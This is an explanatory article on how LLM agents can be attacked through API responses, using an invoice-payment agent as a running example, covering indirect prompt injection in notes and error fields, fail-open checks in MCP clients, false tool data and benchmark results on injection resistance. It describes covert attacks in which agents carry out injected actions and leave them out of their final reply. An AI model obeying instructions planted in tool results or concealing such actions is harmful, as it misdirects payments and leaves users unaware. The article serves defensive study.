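# API responses as an attack surface for LLM agents: returned data, error states and default-allow

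## What an agent does with an API response

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that lets a language model choose and call tools in a loop until a task is done. Many of those tools are outside services, which the program reaches through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. An API response is whatever the service returns to a call, including any status code, headers, data or error text, and it may be empty. The agent chooses its next step based on the response, so a bad response can lead to a bad action.

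This can happen in two ways. First, the text of a response can contain instructions that the model follows as though its user had typed them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The second way doesn't require an attacker. Before acting, agents often use fixed rules, a classifier or another model to check some content or the proposed action. If that check fails, returns nothing or never runs, the program around the model may treat the missing answer as permission.

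An API response is unverified until a required check on it has passed, and developers disagree about how agents should treat unverified responses. Some rely on the model to ignore instructions in data. Some let the agent continue when a check is unavailable, while others stop it until the check completes. Others let the agent use unverified data as information but not as instructions.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices. An invoice for €4,800 arrives by email with an account number at the bottom. The agent calls a supplier API, which returns the supplier's record: legal name, payment terms, the account on file and a free-text notes field. It then sends the name and the account number to a second API, run by a bank-data company, which compares them and returns "match" or "no match". On a match, the agent calls a payment tool.

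*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent call a tool its task never required from attacks that only change the arguments of a call it was going to make anyway. The invoice agent already has to call the payment tool, so a thief would only need to change the account number. The paper describes this second kind of attack as harder to defend against, because taking tools away from the agent does not help.

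### One turn of the loop

He and colleagues also give a compact description of the loop. At step $t$ the model reads a context

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1}),$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ the agent's earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ the earlier observations, a term that covers API return values and status codes. From this context the model produces the next action $A_t$, which may contain tool calls, each with a function name and arguments. Running the calls yields new observations $O_t$. The program appends them to the context, which becomes $H_{t+1}$, and the model reads again. When the model's output contains no tool call, the loop stops.

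In one turn of the invoice case, the model writes a proposed call to the bank-data service, with the supplier's name and an account number as arguments. The call is only text at this point, and nothing has been sent. The program parses the text, perhaps tests it against a rule, and sends the request. When the reply arrives, the program checks the status and maybe a field or two, then retries, stops or continues. Then it copies some or all of the reply into the context and calls the model again.

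The formula compresses the program's part to almost nothing. Observations pass from the outside world into the context in a single move, whereas in real software a developer has written code that decides which branch to take and how much of the reply to hand on. The formula does bring out how long a reply lasts. $H_t$ contains every earlier observation, so the notes field from the supplier lookup is still in front of the model two calls later, when it writes the payment. (Some agents trim or summarise old steps, which shortens this memory without necessarily removing the part that matters.)

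### Two readers

Both the program and the model read an API response. The program uses code to compare values in the status and certain named fields. The model reads the account number, the notes field and any error message as words in one stream of text.

Program code and a language model fail in different ways when they handle an API response. With code, the developer has to have foreseen the reply. Suppose the bank-data service returns status 200, the web's code for success, with a body reporting that its register is offline. Code that tests only the status treats this as a completed confirmation, though a model reading the same reply would probably catch the word "offline". The model is more vulnerable to text planted in the response. If the supplier's notes ask for all future payments to go to a new account, the code ignores the notes and branches as usual, but the model may copy the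 new account into the payment call, because models do not reliably separate instructions from the information they fetch.

### How the Model Context Protocol returns results

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A server offers tools, and a client inside the agent program calls them. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. According to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main software development kits (SDKs) had close to half a billion downloads a month. The current revision of the specification is dated 2026-07-28, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next one.

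Every reply holds either a `result` or an `error`. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) rules, the result of a tool call can have these parts:

- `resultType`, which is `complete` for a finished answer and `input_required` when the server needs more information first
- `content`, a list of text, images, audio, links or embedded files
- `structuredContent`, an optional JSON value (JSON is a standard text format for data)
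- `isError`, an optional true-or-false mark for a tool that failed

A tool result in the Model Context Protocol can carry data for both the model and the program. The Kotlin SDK's reference page for the protocol, *CallToolResult*, describes `content` as what the LLM will see and `structuredContent` as machine-readable output. A server that sends structured data should also send the same data as text for older clients, but this is only a recommendation, and the two versions can differ. In the specification's example of a user list, the structured part gives each user an id that the text leaves out. That difference is harmless, but a bank-data reply with "no match" in the structured field and "account confirmed" in the text would give the program and the model opposite answers.

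A server may also publish an `outputSchema`, which describes the form of its structured results. The results must then conform to the schema, and clients should validate them against it. A schema can require an account number to have the right length and characters, but the thief's account number would meet that requirement too.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server reports failures in two ways. When the request itself is at fault, for instance because it is badly formed, the server sends a protocol error, which is an `error` with a numeric code and a message. When the tool runs into a problem, such as a failure in an API it calls or a date in the wrong format, the server sends a tool error, which is an ordinary `result` with `isError` set to true and the explanation in `content`. MCP's *Errors* guide for the TypeScript SDK advises developers to "pick by audience". According to the guide,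 the model reads tool errors and can try again with better arguments, while the host program handles protocol errors and the model never sees them. The specification, however, allows clients to show the model protocol errors as well. An earlier MCP proposal, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, classed faulty arguments as tool errors so that models could correct them without human help.

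Many failures reach the program with a success status. modelcontextprotocol.info's *MCP Tools Explained* records twelve requests to a test server built with version 2.3.0 of the official Python SDK. Ten returned HTTP status 200, but five of those were failures, including a tool that crashed and a tool that did not exist. The other two requests were badly formed and returned HTTP 400 (bad request). The specification lists an unknown tool as a protocol error, so a careful client has to recognise that failure in either form. Apollo GraphQL's *Error handling* documentation, for a commercial MCP server, describes the same pattern, a successful response with `isError` inside it.

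How much of the original error wording reaches the model depends on the SDK. In TypeScript, when a tool's code throws an exception, the exception's message becomes the text of the result. The Python server in the test sent only a stock sentence naming the failed tool. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) describes MCP as treating all responses, including errors, as unstructured text with equal trust. That overlooks `structuredContent` and `isError`, which a program can use. The description is more accurate for the model, since an error message enters its context as more text.

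### The states a reply can be in

A program that calls an outside service has to deal with more than success and failure. The bank-data call shows the range.

| State | What the program has | Example from the bank-data call |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A complete reply in the expected form | "Match" or "no match" |
| Success with an error inside it | A success status around a report of failure | Status 200, `isError` true, register offline |
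| Error | An explicit failure code | Status 500, the code for a server fault |
| Timeout | No reply before the deadline | Silence for thirty seconds |
| Empty | A valid reply with no data | Status 200 and an empty list |
| Malformed | A reply that the program cannot parse, or that breaks the schema | A login page where JSON should be |
| Partial | Some of the answer | The name compared, the account number still pending |
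| Skipped | No reply, because no call went out | A "known supplier" flag bypasses the service |

An API call can succeed and still return a reason not to act. For example, "no match" is a valid reply and a reason to withhold payment. In MCP, a server can also return a partial reply, `input_required`, to request a missing detail or the user's confirmation. Because this is not an error, a program that checks only for errors could mistake it for the final answer.

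The bank-data call also checks the account number, so like any check it can be in an error state or a skipped state. A check is in an error state when the program attempted it but it did not finish properly, as with a timeout or an unreadable reply. It is in a skipped state when it never ran on the content, even though the surrounding request may report success. Skipped checks are hard to notice because they leave no error. The Model Context Protocol guide for TypeScript documents a small example, in which the SDK does not validate a result against its `outputSchema` when `isError` is true. Presumably this is because an error message has no weather or bank data to validate, but the message still goes to the model.

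Timeouts need more care when the call changes something. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) recommends a time limit on every request, after which the client should cancel, stop waiting and ignore any late reply. But the cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work. This hardly matters for a supplier lookup, but with the payment tool, the money may have left the account while the agent has no record of success. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a connection that breaks in the middle of a reply now loses the request, and the client must issue it again under a new request ID. Unless the payment service recognises duplicates some other way, such as by invoice number, the company could pay twice.

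### Fail open, fail closed and default-allow

To fail open is to let an action proceed when its check fails or is missing. To fail closed is to block the action in the same circumstances. Default-allow is a rule that permits anything not explicitly refused, so that missing answers count as approval. The difference can be as small as this:

```
if answer != "no match": pay()    # default-allow
if answer == "match": pay()       # pays only on a positive answer
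```

Both lines pay on "match" and refuse on "no match", so a developer who tests them only with those two replies will see no difference. After a timeout, an empty reply or a skipped call, `answer` holds neither value, so the first line pays and the second does not. The first line can fail open like this without anyone having decided that it should. A developer can also choose to fail open, by catching the timeout and treating it as a match.

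MCP contains rules of both sorts. `isError` is optional, and according to both the Kotlin reference page and the PHP SDK's page, *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*, developers should assume success when it is missing. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes `resultType` compulsory but requires clients to read a missing one as `complete`, for compatibility with older servers. A value that the client does not recognise is invalid. Responses without `resultType` will be around for a while because the TypeScript SDK keeps to the 2025 protocol until a developer opts in to the new one, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* guide. The specification is stricter about schemas. If validation fails because a schema refers to an outside file that the client has not loaded, the schema should be rejected "rather than silently treated as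 permissive".

None of these defaults approves a payment by itself. `isError` indicates only whether the tool failed. A payment can be wrongly approved when a developer treats the absence of an error as confirmation of who owns the account, which only the bank-data service can provide.

The specification requires ("must") servers to sanitise their outputs, but only recommends ("should") that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, set timeouts and keep logs. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. In standards language, an implementer may set aside a "should" for good reason.

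The requirement on servers gives the invoice agent little protection, because a hostile operator of the supplier API will ignore it and the agent's client cannot tell whether an operator has complied. Even the server's name in a reply is self-reported, and the Model Context Protocol specification advises against relying on it for security decisions. The agent therefore depends on its client to validate replies. The list of client duties gives no procedure for this beyond the schema and no rule for a validation that starts but never finishes, so whoever builds the agent has to write the code that handles that case.

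## How returned data comes to carry instructions

A schema cannot keep out instructions because it checks the form of the data, not its meaning. If it requires the notes field to be a string, an instruction to the agent passes as easily as a remark about opening hours. Once the record reaches the context, only the model's training determines whether the model follows the instruction.

### One sequence of tokens

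The program around a model stores the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages and the tool results as separate entries in a list, each labeled with its role. Before each call, software joins the entries into one string, with a marker before each to show its role, and splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives only this sequence of tokens, including the markers, and uses all of it to compute which token is likely to come next.

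Every earlier token can affect what the model outputs next. Tool results have to affect it, or the agent couldn't use an account number it had just looked up. Developers want the model to use the facts in a tool result without following any instructions there, but the computation has no step that separates the two. Instead, developers train models to obey text that follows a user marker and to treat text that follows a tool marker as information. The model learns this from examples, and it also picks up other cues to a text's role, such as style and word choice.

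Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers influence models compared with those other cues. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which marker it had seen. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then placed users' messages from 200 real conversations behind a tool marker, as happens when an agent reads a command hidden in a web page, and applied the classifier. In four models, it still rated the text 76–88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool". Stating in plain words that a passage came from the user also moved its rating towards the user role.

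In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% when the injected command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most. The four models in the main comparison had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Larger models may distinguish between roles better, a question Ye and colleagues leave to future work.

An older measure needs only a model's outputs. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treat a model as a function $g(s, d)$ of an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. They add a short extra task $x$, either to the instruction, where the model should carry it out, or to the data, where the model should only process it. The separation score is the expected difference between the two outputs:

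$$\operatorname{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of test cases and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between two output distributions. A model that merely joined its two inputs would score zero, because it would receive the same text either way.

Nobody can compute this score directly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues check whether a telltale word appears in the answer. In one case, the model must judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch that ends with the question of what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model has carried out the request. Microsoft's Phi-3 gave both the sentiment and the word, while Google's small Gemma-2B gave only the sentiment. The practical score starts with the cases where the word appears when the request is in the instruction,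 and counts how many lack it when the request is in the data. Over a set of 9,160 cases, none of the models tested achieved high separation. The models date from 2024, and current ones resist far more known attacks, but the test is useful because it contains no attacks.

### What a database does differently

Databases used to have a similar problem, and developers solved it. Suppose a program looks up a supplier by pasting the name into a query written in SQL, the standard database language. A supplier called O'Brien breaks the query, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. Someone who chooses a name with more care can make the database run a command of their own, which is called SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this by leaving a gap where the name will go:

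```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends the name separately from the command. The database fixes the command's structure before filling in the name, so the characters in the name can no longer alter the command. It treats "O'Brien" as seven characters to compare.

A prompt has no such gap. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that a language model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. Tags around the data, special training and injection detectors all add that distinction to a technology that lacks it, so he thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He suggests calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that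 someone with fewer privileges induces to use its privileges for them. The invoice agent becomes one if a person who cannot make payments uses the notes field to get the agent to make one.

Models convert every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and instructions and data share the same space of vectors. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model as long as nothing enforces a separation between control and data. The paper compares the model to an ordinary computer, which keeps code and data in one memory and cannot tell them apart without outside enforcement.

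Computers did get that enforcement, though. Zverev and colleagues point out that processors can mark regions of memory as not executable, and that the major operating systems have used this for more than twenty years. The theorem rules out a guarantee from the model alone. It doesn't determine how often attacks succeed, and the program can still refuse any payment the model proposes.

### OWASP's API10:2023

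Security specialists had a name for careless use of other companies' API responses before agents became common. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, added "Unsafe Consumption of APIs" (API10:2023) to its API top ten in 2023. Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks* links the new entry to the rapid growth in third-party API use.

The entry, which a developer's site reproduces as *Unsafe Consumption of APIs*, starts from a habit. Developers tend to trust data from third-party APIs more than what users type, especially when the provider is a well-known company, and so they check it less. By OWASP's criteria, a program may be vulnerable if it

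- talks to other APIs over an unencrypted connection
- does not properly validate and sanitise their data before processing it or passing it on
- follows redirects blindly
- sets no limit on the resources it spends on processing replies
- sets no timeouts

OWASP advises assessing a provider's security before relying on it, encrypting every connection, validating and sanitising all returned data, and keeping a list of where an API may redirect. According to the security company ThreatX (2023), OWASP rates the weakness as common and easy to exploit, with severe technical impact. But an attacker needs to find out which services the target uses, and that information is usually not public.

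Much of this carries over to agents unchanged. A timeout or a list of permitted redirects works as well for an agent as for any other client, because ordinary code enforces it. The advice to validate and sanitise carries over less well. A developer putting data into a database knows which characters are dangerous, and a parameterised query makes even those harmless. Developers can't list the dangerous inputs to a language model, because any sentence might work as an instruction. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

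An injected command can also run in more places in an agent than in conventional software, where returned text does damage only if code passes it to an interpreter, such as a database engine. A careful reviewer can search for the places where that happens. In an agent, the model is the interpreter, and by default it processes every reply. An injected command can then do whatever the agent's tools allow, which may include sending email and moving money as well as reading a database.

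The timing of an injection also matters, because earlier replies stay in the context. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao et al., 2026) tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, and grouped attacks by the round in which the injected text first arrived. In four-round tasks, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. The paper attributes the difference to the agent rereading the text at every later decision. That can't be the only reason, because text that arrives in the last round leaves the agent hardly any steps in which to do harm, and in three-round tasks the success rates for the first two rounds were close, at 40.3% and 35.0%.

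### Who can write into a response

A provider may be hostile from the start. *Poison everywhere* (Kosman, 2025) describes a weather tool whose code and description are harmless. The tool passes on whatever an outside weather service returns, which is sometimes an error message requesting a private file. Such a service can return normal data during testing and send the malicious error only when the traffic looks like real use, so a developer who reviewed the tool before installing it would find nothing wrong.

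An attacker may also take over an honest provider's service. The agent's program is unlikely to detect this, because the replies still come from the usual address in the usual format. In one of OWASP's scenarios, attackers compromise a service that stores medical records and make it answer with a permanent redirect to their own server. The calling program then resends its request there, including the patient data. OWASP's concern is the leaked data, but when the caller is an agent, the redirect also lets the attackers put their own text into its context.

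The easiest way for an attacker to put instructions into returned data is through a provider that works as intended and stores what other people write. OWASP's example is a service that supplies details of businesses. An attacker registers a business with a database command in its listing, then gets the target program to look that business up. In another scenario, the command is the name of a code repository. When a language model receives the data, ordinary sentences can replace the command. Wen and colleagues mention product reviews in an online shop, and David C imagines a job applicant who hides a request for an interview in a CV. Ye and colleagues cite research in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person and turn on a boiler. In such cases, the attacker needs only a customer account or an email address.

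If the connection is unencrypted, someone between the agent and the provider can also alter replies. Encryption with proper certificate checks prevents this and confirms which server sent the reply, but not who wrote the notes field. A program that follows a redirect to an unfamiliar server may also be securely connected to the wrong party.

In the invoice case, the program treats the supplier API as one source, but the company that runs the API, the supplier's staff, a customer leaving a comment and a thief with a stolen password may all have contributed to the same JSON object. Anyone deciding how far to trust the data has to consider them as separate sources.

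### Where the text can sit

Free-text fields such as notes, descriptions, reviews and support tickets are the obvious place for instructions because they are designed to hold whole sentences. Short fields such as a company name have less room, but often enough, as OWASP's example of a repository name shows.

Field names also reach the model, because the program usually passes on the whole JSON object as text. Kosman tried several positions in the schema that an MCP server sends to describe its tools, using the code editor Cursor as the client. An instruction in an undeclared extra field worked, and so did a parameter name that hinted at a private file, with no other instruction. Text in the list of required parameters influenced the model, but Cursor then rejected the call. Text in the field for a parameter's type failed because Cursor checks types strictly. These tests used tool descriptions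 rather than tool responses, but both end up as tokens in the same context, so unexpected field names in a response probably deserve the same suspicion.

Links in a response can bring in text from other sources. If the supplier's record contains the address of a "current terms" page and the agent opens it, the text on that page also enters the context. The supplier API's operator may have no control over the page, and the developer may never have heard of the site that hosts it.

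Some services return suggestions for what the caller should do next. These are convenient for software but hard to distinguish from an injection. A Japanese translation of OWASP's entry, *API10:2023 API の安全でない使用 (Unsafe Consumption of APIs)*, ends with text addressed to AI agents that suggests a further request. The suggestion is harmless, but an agent that follows it makes a request its user never asked for.

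Much of this text is unnecessary for the task. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) examines cases of indirect prompt injection and finds that tools often return more data than the agent needs, with the injection often in the surplus. In the paper's example, an agent that needs one email address to send a message calls a contact lookup, which also returns a mobile number, a postal address, a description and comments. The data that the agent does need usually has a predictable form, such as a date or an email address, and an instruction rarely fits that form. Yu and colleagues' defence therefore extracts only the required values. They acknowledge that an agent summarising an email needs the whole body, so there is no surplus to remove.

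The invoice agent is nearer to the contact lookup, since it has no use for the supplier's notes.

### False data

An API response can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and distinguishes it from attribution confusion, in which the agent mistakes someone else's instruction for its user's. An agent must read data to make decisions, so whoever controls the data can influence the decisions, even if the agent identifies every source correctly.

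Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, isolated this effect. They placed a program, called a proxy, between data-analysis agents and their tools. It changed the results of successful calls but left the underlying tables the same. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool finds Store B with $450,000, and the proxy changes the label to Store A. The reply contains no error or instruction, and the amount is plausible because it is correct. Agents built on three frameworks succeeded on 92–99% of 118 tasks with true results, and altering the results lowered success by 26 to 39 percentage points. Some runs never received an altered result, so the loss among those that did must have been larger. Most tables had under a dozen rows, and an agent could have checked the original rows. When the proxy altered only one result, a second attempt often recovered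 the right answer, but when it kept altering them, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong one.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to what they already know by giving 14 models plausible false results from three tools and counting how often the false content reached the final answer. High adoption of tool results is not a fault in itself, since agents call tools to learn things. The study therefore also counted adoption only for items that a model had answered correctly without the tool.

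| Tool | False content adopted | Adopted where the model had been right on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results. Even absurd replacements, such as the number 11 for the German chancellor, appeared in 12.6% of search answers. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted plausible false search results about half the time. Some models questioned a result or gave the right value in their written reasoning but still repeated the false value in their final answer, usually without warning the user.

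Models in the search test adopted false claims more often about facts that change quickly than about facts that never change. A supplier's bank account is an extreme case because a model can't know it beforehand, so the invoice agent would probably accept a false account number more readily than a false claim about Laika.

False data and injected instructions require an attacker to control different fields. To mislead the agent with a false account number alone, an attacker must be able to change the account field, which the provider or the supplier's administrator can do but a commenter cannot. With an injected instruction, someone who can write only in the notes may still change the account in the payment call, even though the API never let them edit that value. A filter that looks for instructions may catch the note, but it would miss a false account number because the number contains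 no instruction.

### The supplier lookup, step by step

Suppose a clerk at the supplier adds a note to the company's record, asking customers to email a confirmation after each delivery. She means it for human bookkeepers. The supplier has also changed banks, and the invoice shows the new account number, but the record still has the old one.

The agent requests the record. The reply has status 200 and valid JSON, the account number has the right length, and the note is a string, so the reply passes all the program's format checks. The program then copies the whole object into the context, where the clerk's request becomes a short run of tokens after a tool marker, in the same sequence as the user's instruction to pay the invoice.

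The model may respond with both the bank-data call that the task requires and an email confirming the delivery. Zverev and colleagues show a similar case in a simulated email client. The model was told to summarise emails and never to act on requests in them, but when a colleague's message asked the recipient for a confirmation, it called the tool to send one. If the invoice agent has an email tool and the program doesn't block the email, the supplier gets a confirmation for goods that may not have arrived.

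Without the notes field, the request would never have reached the model, and the agent would still have had everything it needed to make the payment. The record would still contain the old account number, because the agent needs an account number. The agent sends that number and the supplier's name to the bank-data service. The supplier hasn't closed its old account, so the service correctly returns "match", and the agent pays €4,800 into an account that the supplier no longer uses. To catch the mistake, the program would have to compare the record with the invoice and stop if the account numbers differ.

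## The view that the model should learn to ignore instructions in data

The clerk's note in the supplier's record would do no harm if the model treated it as meant for someone else and continued processing the invoice. Model developers train models to do this, and the simplest policy for agent builders is to rely on that training, putting every API response into the context and trusting the model to obey only the people it works for.

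The main attraction of training the model is that the training applies to every service the agent uses, even ones that didn't exist at the time. A schema or filter has to fit a particular tool, so a company that connects its agent to forty services has to write forty sets of rules and revise them when a provider adds a field. Training may also prevent problems other than injection. OpenAI argues that models are following the wrong instruction when they produce disallowed content, reveal private information or obey injected text, so training that corrects this should help with all three.

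Learning to ignore instructions in data also lets the agent keep free text. Extracting only the required values, as Yu and colleagues propose, would remove both the clerk's request for a confirmation and a note that the supplier had changed banks. That note might have stopped the €4,800 from going to the old account. A format rule can't separate the two, but a well-trained model could use the note and ignore the request.

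### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's system message above the user's messages, and tool results below both. To build training examples, they added lower-ranked instructions to ordinary tasks. When an added instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, they trained the model to follow both. When it conflicted, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without the added instruction. They also planted instructions in web pages and other tool results, but treated all of these as conflicts.

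The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo also resisted kinds of attack it had not seen in training. The view depends on this generalisation, because nobody can train a model on every sentence an attacker might write. OpenAI has since trained models on more tasks of this kind and reports that they follow safety rules in system prompts more closely and resist more injections in tool outputs.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, makes the ranking a written rule. Every instruction has an authority level, which determines what the model should do when instructions conflict. In the October 2025 version, tool outputs have "no authority" by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can give them authority, for example by asking the agent to follow the steps in a setup file. Agents would be much less useful without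 that exception, but it means the model must decide, for example, whether a user who says "pay this according to the supplier's record" has delegated authority to the notes field.

A ranking also helps only if the model correctly identifies where a passage came from. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models often mistook text marked as tool output for the user's words. A model that makes this mistake can apply the ranking perfectly and still obey an attacker. The habit of ignoring instructions in data might also weaken when the text arrives as an error message, a possibility Patel and Pai tested in *VATS*.

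### Current resistance figures

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. From the entries it has built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that worked across several models, in 37 scenarios where the agent could do something irreversible, such as leak private data or make an unintended payment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts:

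| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, so these figures come close to measuring the trained habit alone. They had classifiers for dangerous cyber and biology requests, which passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, that resisted about as well. Most successful attacks were on agents that operate a graphical interface. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to the invoice agent's work, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0% at fifteen attempts.

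Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and a successor in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5 came out between the two and performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant to injection than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. This matters to a company that picks a small model to process invoices in bulk.

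Other developers' models did worse on the September benchmark. Prompt injections succeeded within fifteen attempts 9.2% of the time against the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most. In an earlier round, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. These models predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 series, whose rates may be quite different.

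The rates also depend on how new the attacks are. In that earlier round, in July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time. By September, Gray Swan had added new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

An attacker who adapts to the model is a harder test than a fixed list. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that learns from its results. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer models. Anthropic ran the test with and without its probes, which inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them. With the models reasoning before they acted, the results were:

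| Model | Successful attempts, probes off | Scenarios broken, probes off | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 on the benchmark but worse against Shade. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was only 0.3% at fifteen attempts. Shade has advantages that a real attacker usually lacks, since it practised on the test scenarios and could keep trying after fifty failures. Even so, a developer who had seen only the benchmark would have badly underestimated how vulnerable Fable 5.1 was to a determined attacker.

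### What the final reply leaves out

An agent that follows an injected instruction may still report the action in its final reply, which gives the user a chance to cancel a payment or change a password back. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often this happens. They ran 949 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. They split the usual attack success rate into covert successes, where the final reply gives no sign of the injected action, and overt successes, where it does. GPT-4o classified the replies, and the researchers found that its classifications agreed well with those of human reviewers.

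They also designed an attack to produce covert successes. Its text is worded as a further request from the user and steers the agent back to the original task once the injected one is done. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded, with covert successes in brackets.

| Model | No defence | Prompt says to ignore instructions in tool results | Injection detector | Check on every tool call |
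|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 (36.0) | 56.9 (21.0) | 12.4 (7.6) | 11.2 (10.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 (23.8) | 31.6 (21.5) | 7.5 (5.2) | 5.2 (4.1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 (17.9) | 32.2 (15.6) | 9.1 (6.0) | 4.0 (3.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 (38.5) | 31.0 (26.3) | 6.6 (4.6) | 20.2 (17.9) |

With no defence, the final reply gave no sign of 47% to 80% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Telling the model in its prompt to ignore instructions in tool results, a low-effort substitute for training, helped Gemini noticeably and the others little or not at all. Checking whether each tool call served the user's task worked far better. But the replies gave no sign of 74% to 96% of the attacks that got past this check, so users would have noticed a smaller share of them than with no defence.

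This can happen without the model lying, because the final reply tends to describe whatever the agent did last. In 2,087 successful runs of older attacks, Lee and colleagues found that about 71% of the overt ones ended right after the injected action, while in about 68% of the covert ones the agent returned to the user's task before finishing.

All four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the attack would probably succeed much less often against Fable 5.1. There is less reason to expect newer models to stop hiding the attacks that succeed, because training a model to resist instructions doesn't train it to report fully when it follows one. In the invoice case, the reply "Invoice paid, €4,800" would be true whoever received the money. A reply that included the thief's account number would count as overt in the study, though few people know their suppliers' account numbers well enough to notice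 the wrong one. The program's log of every call and its arguments is better evidence, because the model doesn't write it.

### Repeated attempts

The main objection to relying on the model is that an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. A model that resists 99% of attempts would therefore have about a 63% chance of giving way at least once in a hundred attempts. A parameterised query, by contrast, stops the hundredth attempt as reliably as the first. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

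The formula overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent, but the measured risk is still high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that 2025 model of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The Shade results have the same pattern. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had a 9.26% chance of success, practically no scenario would have survived 200 attempts, yet nine of the 40 did. Some situations seem to be much harder to exploit than others, and repeating an attack that the model has already resisted gains little.

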